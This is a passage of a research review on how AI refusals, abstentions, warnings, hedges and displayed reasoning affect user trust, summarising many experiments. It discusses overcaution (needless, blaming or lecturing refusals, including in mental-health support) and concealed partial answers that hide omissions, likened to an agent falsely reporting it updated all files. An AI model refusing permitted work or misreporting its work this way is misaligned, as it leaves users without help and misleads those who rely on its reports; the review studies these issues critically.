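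The AI showed one group "No advice available" on two decisions between the third and the sixth, while the other group got advice every time. On the last two decisions, the AI told everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers recorded how many switched.

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest accepted 38.2% of the advice in the always-advising group and 53.3% in the abstention group. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but not significantly. The difference between the two responses was significant, so self-rated experts seem to respond to abstention more favourably than others. People's actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict who would respond favourably.

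Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts receptive to advice, without making them more receptive than they were at the start. When their first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session in the group whose AI always gave advice, and went from 60.6% to 67.2% in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that evaluating constant advice tires people who are confident in their own judgement. Self-rated experts in the abstention group reported less mental effort in dealing with the AI (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but in the researchers' analysis this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

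#### A good reason for random silence

The AI abstained at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of silence from the effect of any particular rule for abstaining, but participants believed otherwise. The instructions told the abstention group that the AI would offer advice "only when they would be highly valuable to you", and that its recommendations reflected high confidence. A self-rated expert could therefore take "No advice available" to mean that they were doing fine without help. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the system said it was unable to answer, which reflects much worse on the system and doesn't help with the user's question.

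Wolczynski and colleagues found some evidence that the instructions alone did not produce the effect. Self-rated experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first withheld it, and abstention did not raise their confidence in the AI's recommendations. But the researchers acknowledge that the instructions may have had an effect that began only once people saw the AI withhold advice. The results therefore apply to abstention when users have been given a reassuring policy for it, and a company could not honestly state that policy if its product withheld advice at random.

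#### Extra disagreement in the comparison group

The comparison group makes the result harder to interpret. On the two decisions where the abstaining AI stayed silent, the always-advising AI told participants to switch to another good option, whatever they had chosen. Over the first six decisions, it disagreed with participants 3.05 times on average, compared with 1.02 times in the abstention group. People told to swap a good choice for an equally good one may reasonably start ignoring the AI. The low acceptance rate of 38.2% could therefore reflect irritating advice as well as too much advice.

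The researchers checked this and found no sign that disagreement was responsible. Among self-rated experts in the always-advising group, acceptance fell further for those who had experienced fewer disagreements (from 56.7% to 38.2%) than for those who had experienced more (from 56.7% to 45.8%). But there were only 55 of these experts. The two substituted disagreements were the same for everyone, so the number of disagreements varied mainly because the AI also corrected people's poor choices. Those who experienced more disagreements had made more mistakes, so they had better reasons to listen. A comparison group that received two agreeable or neutral comments would be a more convincing test.

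Abstention also led to worse choices while the AI was withholding good advice, an effect that the acceptance rates don't measure. On those decisions, the third to sixth, people in the abstention group ended with a good option 83% of the time, compared with 91% in the always-advising group. On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts did better after abstention (87% against 78%) and everyone else did worse (85% against 90%), so the overall results were almost equal. None of the advice was wrong, so accepting more of it could only help, and we can't determine from this experiment whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

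### When people find out about errors

Participants in these three experiments never learned during the session who had been right, so a false answer could satisfy them, or a wrong label could mislead them, without damaging their opinion of the system. Two other experiments let people see the errors. Neither included refusals, but both show the risk of giving a wrong answer that the user later discovers.

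#### Confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people play a betting game with 60 rounds. In each round, players read a question and an AI system's answer and stated confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. They then learned the outcome and won or lost the money. The questions had invented premises, such as a painting found in a hidden vault in 2020, so players could not rely on their own knowledge or look up the answer.

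In the control group, the simulated AI was right about 70% of the time and stated higher confidence when it was right. Another group had the same experience except on questions 11 to 15, which the AI answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. For the remaining 45 questions, its confidence was again higher when it was right.

Five errors lowered the average bet from 7 to 5 cents, and the bets did not recover. The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows how players did after the fortieth question (more than 20 questions after the last error) and how much they earned from the nineteenth question on.

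| Confident errors | Average late bet | Late decisions that were correct | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

One error had no clear effect on bets, but three did. Late in the game, players in the five-error group could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, at 90% compared with 92%, but they still bet much less. At that accuracy, a player betting 5.3 cents per question would earn about 4.2 cents, while one betting 6.8 cents would earn about 5.4. These players had relearned how to read the AI's confidence but earned less because they didn't act on it, which Lee and See would call disuse.

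Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but this is only partly right, because players bet on their own decision, which could be that the AI was wrong. A small bet may therefore mean that a player has lost confidence in their ability to judge the AI, even if they think no worse of the AI. Either loss of confidence may have much the same effect on whether someone uses an agent's work.

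The experiment also tested the opposite fault, underconfidence, by having the AI give five right answers but state only 10% to 40% confidence in them. This was the experiment's closest equivalent to a needless refusal. Players' bets fell less than after confident errors, but they then earned only about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Excessive caution seems to damage trust less than confident mistakes do, but it can still make a system much less useful.

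Errors on one kind of question also lowered bets on another. When the researchers mixed trivia and mathematics and put all the confident errors in one subject, bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. An agent that confidently misreports one kind of work may therefore lose some of its users' trust in work it does well. This is an argument for abstaining where a system is weak, but a direct test would have to replace the five confident errors with five refusals and see whether later bets fell less.

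#### How bad the error was, and when it came

Some errors that users know about damage trust more than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to review 14 images with an AI classifier. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake by flagging a harmless image. This false alarm was either mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants weren't told about the mistake but could see it by looking at the image.

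Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the severe-error conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, although the classifier had been right on all 13 images before it. When a mild error came last, trust averaged 3.35. One participant summarized, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military scenario, not in the social media one. In the military scenario, a severe error at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no error and 0.91 points lower than a mild error at the end, so the mild error did no measurable harm. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, so some real effects may have been too small to detect. The combined effect of severity and timing also weakened and lost statistical significance when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors.

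Participants' comments suggest why an early mistake may damage trust less. One wrote that the classifier seemed bad after getting the first image wrong, then changed their mind as it got the others right. Some people in the military scenario were less forgiving, and one argued that a system capable of such a mistake would always need human checking.

The timing result may be due to when trust was measured. Participants rated their trust after the last image, so an error there was fresh in their minds and no later correct answers could offset it. The low score of 2.72 may partly be a temporary reaction. The bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study suggest that some loss of trust can last much longer, at least when people have lost money on several confident errors in a row.

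## Experiments on safety refusals and on answers with parts left out

A system that refuses for policy reasons may have the answer, unlike one that abstains, so its developers must decide whether to give nothing, a general outline, or everything but the dangerous details. They must also decide whether to tell the user that something is missing. In experiments, people much preferred a general answer to a flat refusal, but those general answers did not mention that anything had been left out.

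### From a flat refusal to a full answer

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared styles of denial in two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies restrict. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant. Participants generally appreciated a diverting style, in which the model declines the request but offers to discuss something related.

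*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added a reply that gives general information without openly refusing. Its 480 participants in the United States each rated eight replies (3,840 ratings in total). For each rating, the participant read a question and a motive to imagine having, then saw a reply that the researchers had prepared. Every question had a harmless motive and a harmful one. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence.

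The table gives an invented example of each kind of reply to that question, with the average ratings (on scales from 1 to 7) that the published results imply.

| Reply | Example | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | "Cut a notch in a dry board and spin a stick in it until the dust glows." | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | "People have used friction, sunlight and sparks. Results depend on materials and weather." | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
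| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that because fire can cause serious harm." | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | "I can't give specifics, but I can suggest some guides to camping safety." | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. Partial compliance also reduced ratings of helpfulness and people's willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Refusing with a reason worked better than refusing without one, as Nahar and colleagues found for occasional abstentions, but satisfaction was still well below that for partial compliance.

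People were most satisfied with full compliance even when they were playing someone with bad intentions (an average of about 5.4, compared with 5.7 among people with harmless motives). Judging by the published figures, they also considered it the most ethically appropriate reply. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to when a system should refuse.

Zheng and colleagues' regression can't support their conclusion that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. It includes a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, but the motive and the reply already determine that, so the individual coefficients have no clear meaning. Adding the coefficients for each combination of motive and reply gives the opposite result. Satisfaction with a direct refusal was about 2.4 for harmful motives and 1.7 for harmless ones, while satisfaction with partial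 compliance was 4.1 for both. People seem to mind a direct refusal less when they can see why they got it.

The questions were also very mild, with others in the set asking how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. A flat refusal to explain a balanced diet looks like a malfunction, and a general answer may be all that most people want. The gap between partial compliance and refusal could be much smaller for an obviously dangerous request. Participants were playing a role, and the researchers could not check whether they kept to it. They saw only one reply to each question and could not ask a follow-up that might have exposed a vague answer. They also had no task to finish with the information, so a vague answer had no consequences for them.

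#### How reward models scored the same replies

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of a human judge. Zheng and colleagues tested five of these and also used GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the four kinds of refusal, and several models scored direct refusals highest when the user's motive was harmful. Nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely produced partial compliance.

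Zheng and colleagues see this as a mismatch between training and what users want. They may be partly right, but a low score for a deliberately vague answer is not obviously a mistake. The reward models were also inconsistent about safety. On a second set of questions, which looked harmful on the surface, two of them ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive.

### Partial answers that conceal the gap

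Zheng and colleagues use "partial compliance" to mean a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete. Their instructions for generating these replies ruled out any statement about refusing part of the request or about limits to the answer. They describe the effect as "an illusion of compliance". Their usage excludes answers that cover the safe part of a request and openly leave out the rest, which the term could also describe.

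The experiment therefore suggests that people like partial answers when they aren't told something is missing, but it can't show whether they would like them as much if they were told. Such an answer resembles an agent's report that says "I've updated the files" when the agent edited only fourteen of fifteen. The user may be satisfied because they don't know one file was left out.

The transparency ratings suggest that many participants did not fully recognise the concealment. Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, so their ratings could not reflect omissions they hadn't noticed. Partial compliance scored 4.41, and a refusal that stated its reason scored 4.25. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a reply that hides a refusal should have scored far lower than one that announces and explains it. Participants also thought the partially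 compliant chatbot had complied almost fully. They rated its compliance 1.34 points below that of a full answer, compared with 3.39 points below for a refusal with a reason.

Redirection is the closest this experiment comes to an honest partial answer, and people were 1.33 points less satisfied with it than with partial compliance. This could be because the chatbot openly declined, or because it offered related material instead of general information about the question itself. People responded more warmly to diverting denials in the studies by Wester and colleagues, which suggests that openly declining doesn't necessarily make a reply unsatisfying, although those studies did not test replies that concealed the refusal.

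### Removing doubtful claims or making them vague

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, come closer to comparing open and concealed omissions, though they studied factual errors rather than safety. They asked 148 employees of their company, IBM, to act as journalists and read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. Participants could check the biographies on Wikipedia. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were wrong.

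One group read the originals. Two groups read the same text with either the doubtful claims or the sound claims highlighted. For a fourth group, the researchers replaced the doubtful claims with "[..]". For the fifth, they made those claims vaguer, for example by changing a move to Paris in 1950 to a move to another country in the 1950s. Participants also judged whether a statement about each person was correct.

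| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Perceived completeness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 78% |
| Doubtful claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 66% |
| Sound claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 78% |
| Doubtful claims removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 86% |
| Doubtful claims made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 90% |

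Both ways of hiding doubtful claims produced significantly higher trust and perceived correctness than the other three versions. The differences in perceived completeness, relevance, conciseness and coherence could be due to chance. On the statements, the two hiding groups did significantly better than the group that saw doubtful claims highlighted, but not significantly better than the other groups.

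The extra trust was justified, because the versions with parts hidden no longer contained the known errors. But this makes the result weaker evidence that hiding parts itself raises trust, since people may just trust accurate biographies more than ones that are 43% wrong. Separating the two effects would have required a group that read biographies with the errors corrected.

For honest partial answers, the more useful comparison is between removed and vague claims. Only the brackets disclosed an omission, yet average trust was 3.87 in both groups. Disclosure therefore didn't visibly lower trust here, but with about 30 people in each group, a modest drop could have gone undetected, and the brackets didn't show what was missing or why. In interviews before the experiment, most of the six people consulted had preferred a simple mark to unmarked removal, partly because they wanted to know that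 something was gone. The brackets didn't prompt more checking. Participants opened Wikipedia in 59% of tasks with brackets, 56% with vague wording and 58% with the original text.

#### When the user needs to know about the gap

Hiding worked in this experiment because people had already checked every claim and labelled it correctly. Suppose a real system writes 34 claims, 15 of them wrong, and its error detector catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 20% of the right ones. The system would hide 12 wrong claims and about 4 right ones, and 3 of the remaining 18 would still be wrong. Readers can at least look for the lost facts if brackets mark the gaps, but they have no reason to look if smooth, vague prose covers them.

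Some omissions also make a true answer misleading. If a patient asks which of their medicines interact and gets four of the five dangerous combinations, every statement is true, but the patient may take the fifth combination because they reasonably assumed the list was complete. An agent's list of the files it changed or the tests it ran can mislead in the same way. If the agent leaves out an item because it is doubtful, the user can't check that item because they don't know it is missing.

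Do and Geyer exclude high-stakes decisions and flawed systems from their conclusions. As a compromise, they suggest letting readers reveal the hidden text by moving the mouse over it.

### What a test of disclosure would need

Some developers already aim for partial answers that state what they leave out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety rules allow. A reply's reward is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get a reward of 0.1, and a safe outline with useful alternatives 0.6. In one example, GPT-5 declines to specify a circuit for igniting fireworks, lists the details it is withholding, and offers a checklist of questions for the manufacturer.

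Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and found that it made the models' safe replies more helpful. This is encouraging for answers that are openly partial, but the people and programs that graded the replies were not the users who had asked. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of telling users what was left out. The helpfulness score gives credit for transparent refusals, but a vague answer could score just as high if the grader didn't notice that something was missing.

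Anthropic has a similar policy for its model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, from the document that sets out the company's intentions for the model. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make any shortfall clear and not imply that it has done its best, but it need not give its reasons. The policy therefore separates telling users that something is missing from telling them why, although experiments often combine the two.

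A direct test of why people liked partial compliance would give three groups the same general answer, word for word. The first would see only that answer, the second would also read "I have left out the specific steps", and the third would read that sentence and a reason. Satisfaction should barely fall when the sentence is added if people liked partial compliance for its information, but it should fall towards the rating for redirection if they liked it because they mistook it for a full answer.

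Researchers running such a test should also ask people whether the AI's answer left anything out, and give them a task that depends on that answer. People who know about the gap may be less satisfied, but they can look elsewhere before acting. The researchers should then show everyone the full answer and measure trust again, because concealment might look harmless until people discover it. For dangerous requests, they should also compare a general statement that details are missing with a list of what those details are, since the list could help someone who intends harm search for them.

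### Refusals that blame, lecture or redirect

The wording of a refusal also suggests who is at fault. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models and used another model to classify the replies. Of the 3,200 replies, 77% were refusals. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability.

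These reasons place responsibility on different parties. "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" attributes the refusal to the developer's rules, while a reply that calls the request harmful or unethical blames the person who made it. Some replies also lecture the user, such as one that recommends "a respectful and non-harmful approach" to someone who has asked for help with an insult. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, likewise found that chatbot refusals often begin with contrition and then become more moralising. In the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues tested, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026.

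The model also offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, and in 39% it supplied substantial alternative material. In 90% of refusals the model said plainly that it would not comply, so users would usually have known that they were getting a substitute. Li and colleagues use "partial compliance" only for replies that deliver a recognisable part of what the user asked for, which 4% did. That figure therefore isn't comparable with the results for vague replies in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

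About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category condemned the request. Moral criticism may be fair when someone asks how to injure another person, but it is harder to defend when the user is the one at risk. Expressions of concern can also imply blame. One model answered a request about paralysing someone with a knife by suggesting a mental health professional, which Li and colleagues interpret as implying that the user is ill. They studied only the wording of refusals and did not test how users react to it.

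### Refusals in mental health support

To study such reactions, Tang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. The sample is small and self-selected, and the example cases came from news stories and Reddit posts that were mostly negative. The study can therefore show how refusals hurt or help people, but not how often.

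Several users felt the chatbot had misunderstood them. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this patronising, and the change of tone made him worry about what the company might do with his information. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help during an online conflict, although he knew it was a machine with safety rules.

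Users distinguished between hard refusals, which plainly decline, and soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. One woman said hard refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she still preferred them because "they're easy to identify" and showed her that something she had written had triggered the system. She thought soft refusals might seem gentler to newcomers, but after long use she had learned to recognise the standard phrases inside otherwise friendly paragraphs. She called them "camouflaged" and felt that they polluted the voice she relied on for support.

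This is one person's account, but it describes an effect that single-reply experiments can't measure. A concealed refusal might get a better rating at first and later make users suspicious of ordinary replies, while an open refusal gets a worse rating at first but leaves users with less doubt about the rest of the conversation.

Users also wanted refusals that didn't blame them. The same woman liked a message from the companion app Replika that apologised and said it was still learning to discuss the topic. But if the real reason is a fixed rule, "still learning" is a false explanation, and it may encourage the user to try again later. "I'm not allowed to discuss this, and you haven't done anything wrong by asking" would be kind and accurate.

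The professionals generally supported referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's advice was too unpredictable in a crisis. One still warned that giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up". A referral's usefulness depended on the person's circumstances. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre was angry at first but later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. Another user avoided the national crisis line because she feared it would trace her location or send the police. She also found suggestions to take a walk outside insensitive to her disability.

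On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, users and professionals in the survey together rated the short-term effect of the example refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07, close to neutral. A rating taken straight after a refusal may therefore miss later acceptance, as well as people who leave. One user who kept getting refusals from ChatGPT switched to Google's Gemini, which gave her at least some guidance. A safety test would count ChatGPT's refusals as successes if the rules required them, even though the conversation continued on another system.

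## Experiments on warnings, expressions of uncertainty and citations

A refusal gives the user no answer to judge, whereas warnings, expressions of doubt and citations accompany an answer and change how much the user believes it. Any of these three cues can raise or lower trust in a system without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Better judgement or more caution

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. A user who sees no warning accepts 63 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Two warnings might each reduce the number of accepted answers from 81 to 61 but leave the user with very different numbers of right and wrong answers.

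| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63 | 18 | 75 |
| Warning that makes the user more cautious | 49 | 12 | 67 |
| Warning that helps the user tell answers apart | 57 | 4 | 83 |

A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The first warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 20 percentage points. The second helps the user tell right answers from wrong ones, so the user rejects mostly wrong answers. A study that measured only trust or overall acceptance would find the same effect for both warnings.

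A general shift toward caution can still help. In this example, the cautious user rejects six more wrong answers but also 14 more right ones, which reduces total harm if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### General warnings

A standing disclaimer doesn't single out the wrong answers, but in an experiment reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), it had a better effect than a general shift in ratings. The 419 participants, all in the United States, each rated the accuracy of 18 answers to everyday questions: six true, six with a subtle falsehood and six with an obvious one. For example, one true answer gave a colour as white. The subtle version changed it to a pale violet, and the obvious version changed it to a neon green, which it said space agencies were keeping secret.

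Half of the participants also saw a notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The wording came from ChatGPT's disclaimer at the time. The table shows average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and how often participants rated a false answer as inaccurate.

| Answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Spotted without warning | Spotted with warning |
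|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of true ones unchanged, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. It probably prompted them to use what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues similarly note that extra motivation can't help people who lack the knowledge to spot an error. A user who reads "I updated all fifteen files" above a disclaimer lacks that knowledge until they open the files.

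The benefit was also small. Even with the warning, participants missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods, and they were just as willing to "like" or share false answers as people who saw no warning. The typical session lasted about 16 minutes, so the experiment didn't test how people respond once they are used to the notice.

More recent tests of disclaimers add little. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that AI disclaimers can create overconfidence, but its data don't support the claim. The 52 participants read short paragraphs of advice with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, which suggests that the question was a poor measure of influence.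 The idea that disclaimers raise trust rests on comments from some participants, including one who felt that the AI was aware of its limitations. The study didn't compare right advice with wrong advice, so it can't show whether disclaimers help people tell them apart.

Experiments have often not tested whether disclaimers lead people to check an AI's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, lists three experiments that tested a disclaimer, including one that showed medical students the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice during diagnosis. It classifies all three as studies of reliance, not verification.

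Surveys can at least show which notices people like. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also highlighted phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" got about four positive marks for every negative one, compared with 1.5 for "but AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues recommend replacing vague, repeated warnings with specific advice on how to check.

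Telling users to check the results is sensible, but people may like an instruction and still ignore it. One respondent complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". About three-quarters of those who gave a usable answer said they checked at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Checking only then would catch obvious errors but probably miss plausible ones.

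### "I'm not sure, but…"

A system can also express doubt within an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) asked 404 US crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

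One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The fourth group had no AI. The percentages in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
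|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than people who saw plain answers, and got significantly more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, they did no worse when the AI was right and much better when it was wrong, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The group with no AI did best, but the AI search engine was wrong half the time, which made it easy to outperform.

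The improvement is surprising because the hedges were random and so didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on plain answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Occasional hedges seem to have made people more careful with all the system's answers, much as the general warning did in the experiment on hallucinations. This caution could improve accuracy because participants could check answers using the links and the rest of the internet. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones.

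Across individual answers, hedges changed acceptance of right and wrong answers by fairly similar amounts. Impersonal hedges, for example, lowered acceptance by about 12 points for right answers and about 15 for wrong ones.

#### First-person and impersonal wording

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but their evidence for this is limited. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and neither effect was significant. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so impersonal wording may work nearly as well.

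First-person hedges had the better-supported benefit for accuracy, but they clearly made people less willing to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 3.25 with plain answers. Participants' explanations suggest a reason, since about 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources.

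### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Random hedges can make people more careful in general, but hedges that depend on the model's confidence could also help people judge when to be careful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence users normally miss.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these probabilities, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across several versions of the experiment, 301 people judged 40 questions each.

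The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' confidence in two ways. The first was calibration error. They sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence, then averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. If people are 90% confident in the answers in a bin and only 60% are right, that bin has an error of 30 percentage points.

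The second measure was discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Someone can have no calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all, for example by saying "60%" about every answer from a system that is right 60% of the time.

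The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 for discrimination, while people reading the models' default explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. People's calibration error was also much larger, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimation. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, and the models, now several generations old, got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected the models to do as well as they do on easier, everyday questions would have looked overconfident here. The low discrimination scores are harder to explain this way, because they don't depend on people's overall level of confidence.

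#### Longer explanations

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants saw a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone, and there was no sign of a real difference between the two.

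#### Informative hedges

The explanations said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. People believed whichever wording they saw. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated accurate wording by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. In this subset, people's calibration error fell and their discrimination improved, as one would expect when the wording contains real information about which answers are wrong.

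However, no one in the experiment used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable. Over time, users of such a system might learn to depend on its hedges, or too readily accept answers without them.

Better discrimination also did not help participants choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. Participants in the medical experiment could look for more evidence, which may be why even uninformative hedges helped them. A hedge from an agent, such as "I could not test the last file", is most useful if the user can test the file themselves.

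### Displayed reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice errors in the step-by-step reasoning that many AI systems now show with their answers. Each of the 68 participants saw answers to six factual questions. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error, and it ended with a confident sentence, a doubtful sentence or neither. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning began by placing Miami in California.

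| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |
| Confident sentence | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Doubtful sentence | 84% | 3.75 |

Whether a sentence expressed confidence or doubt changed acceptance by 12 points, while a planted error changed it by 8. Both sentences appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so they could raise or lower trust overall but could not help users tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

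The reasoning helped people tell sound arguments from flawed ones, but not necessarily right answers from wrong ones. In the Miami example, people should have accepted the answer despite its bad reasoning, so accepting it less often would be a mistake. A proper test of discrimination would have needed wrong answers with reasoning that looked as good as the reasoning for right ones.

Explanations that look good can persuade users even when the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which participants' final answers agreed with 9 of the 13 wrong answers that ChatGPT first gave them. One participant thought an explanation was good enough to submit as homework.

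### Citations

Citations could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones if they opened the sources and compared them with the answer, but they could also make an answer look well supported even if nobody read them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each typed ten questions of their choice into a website. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

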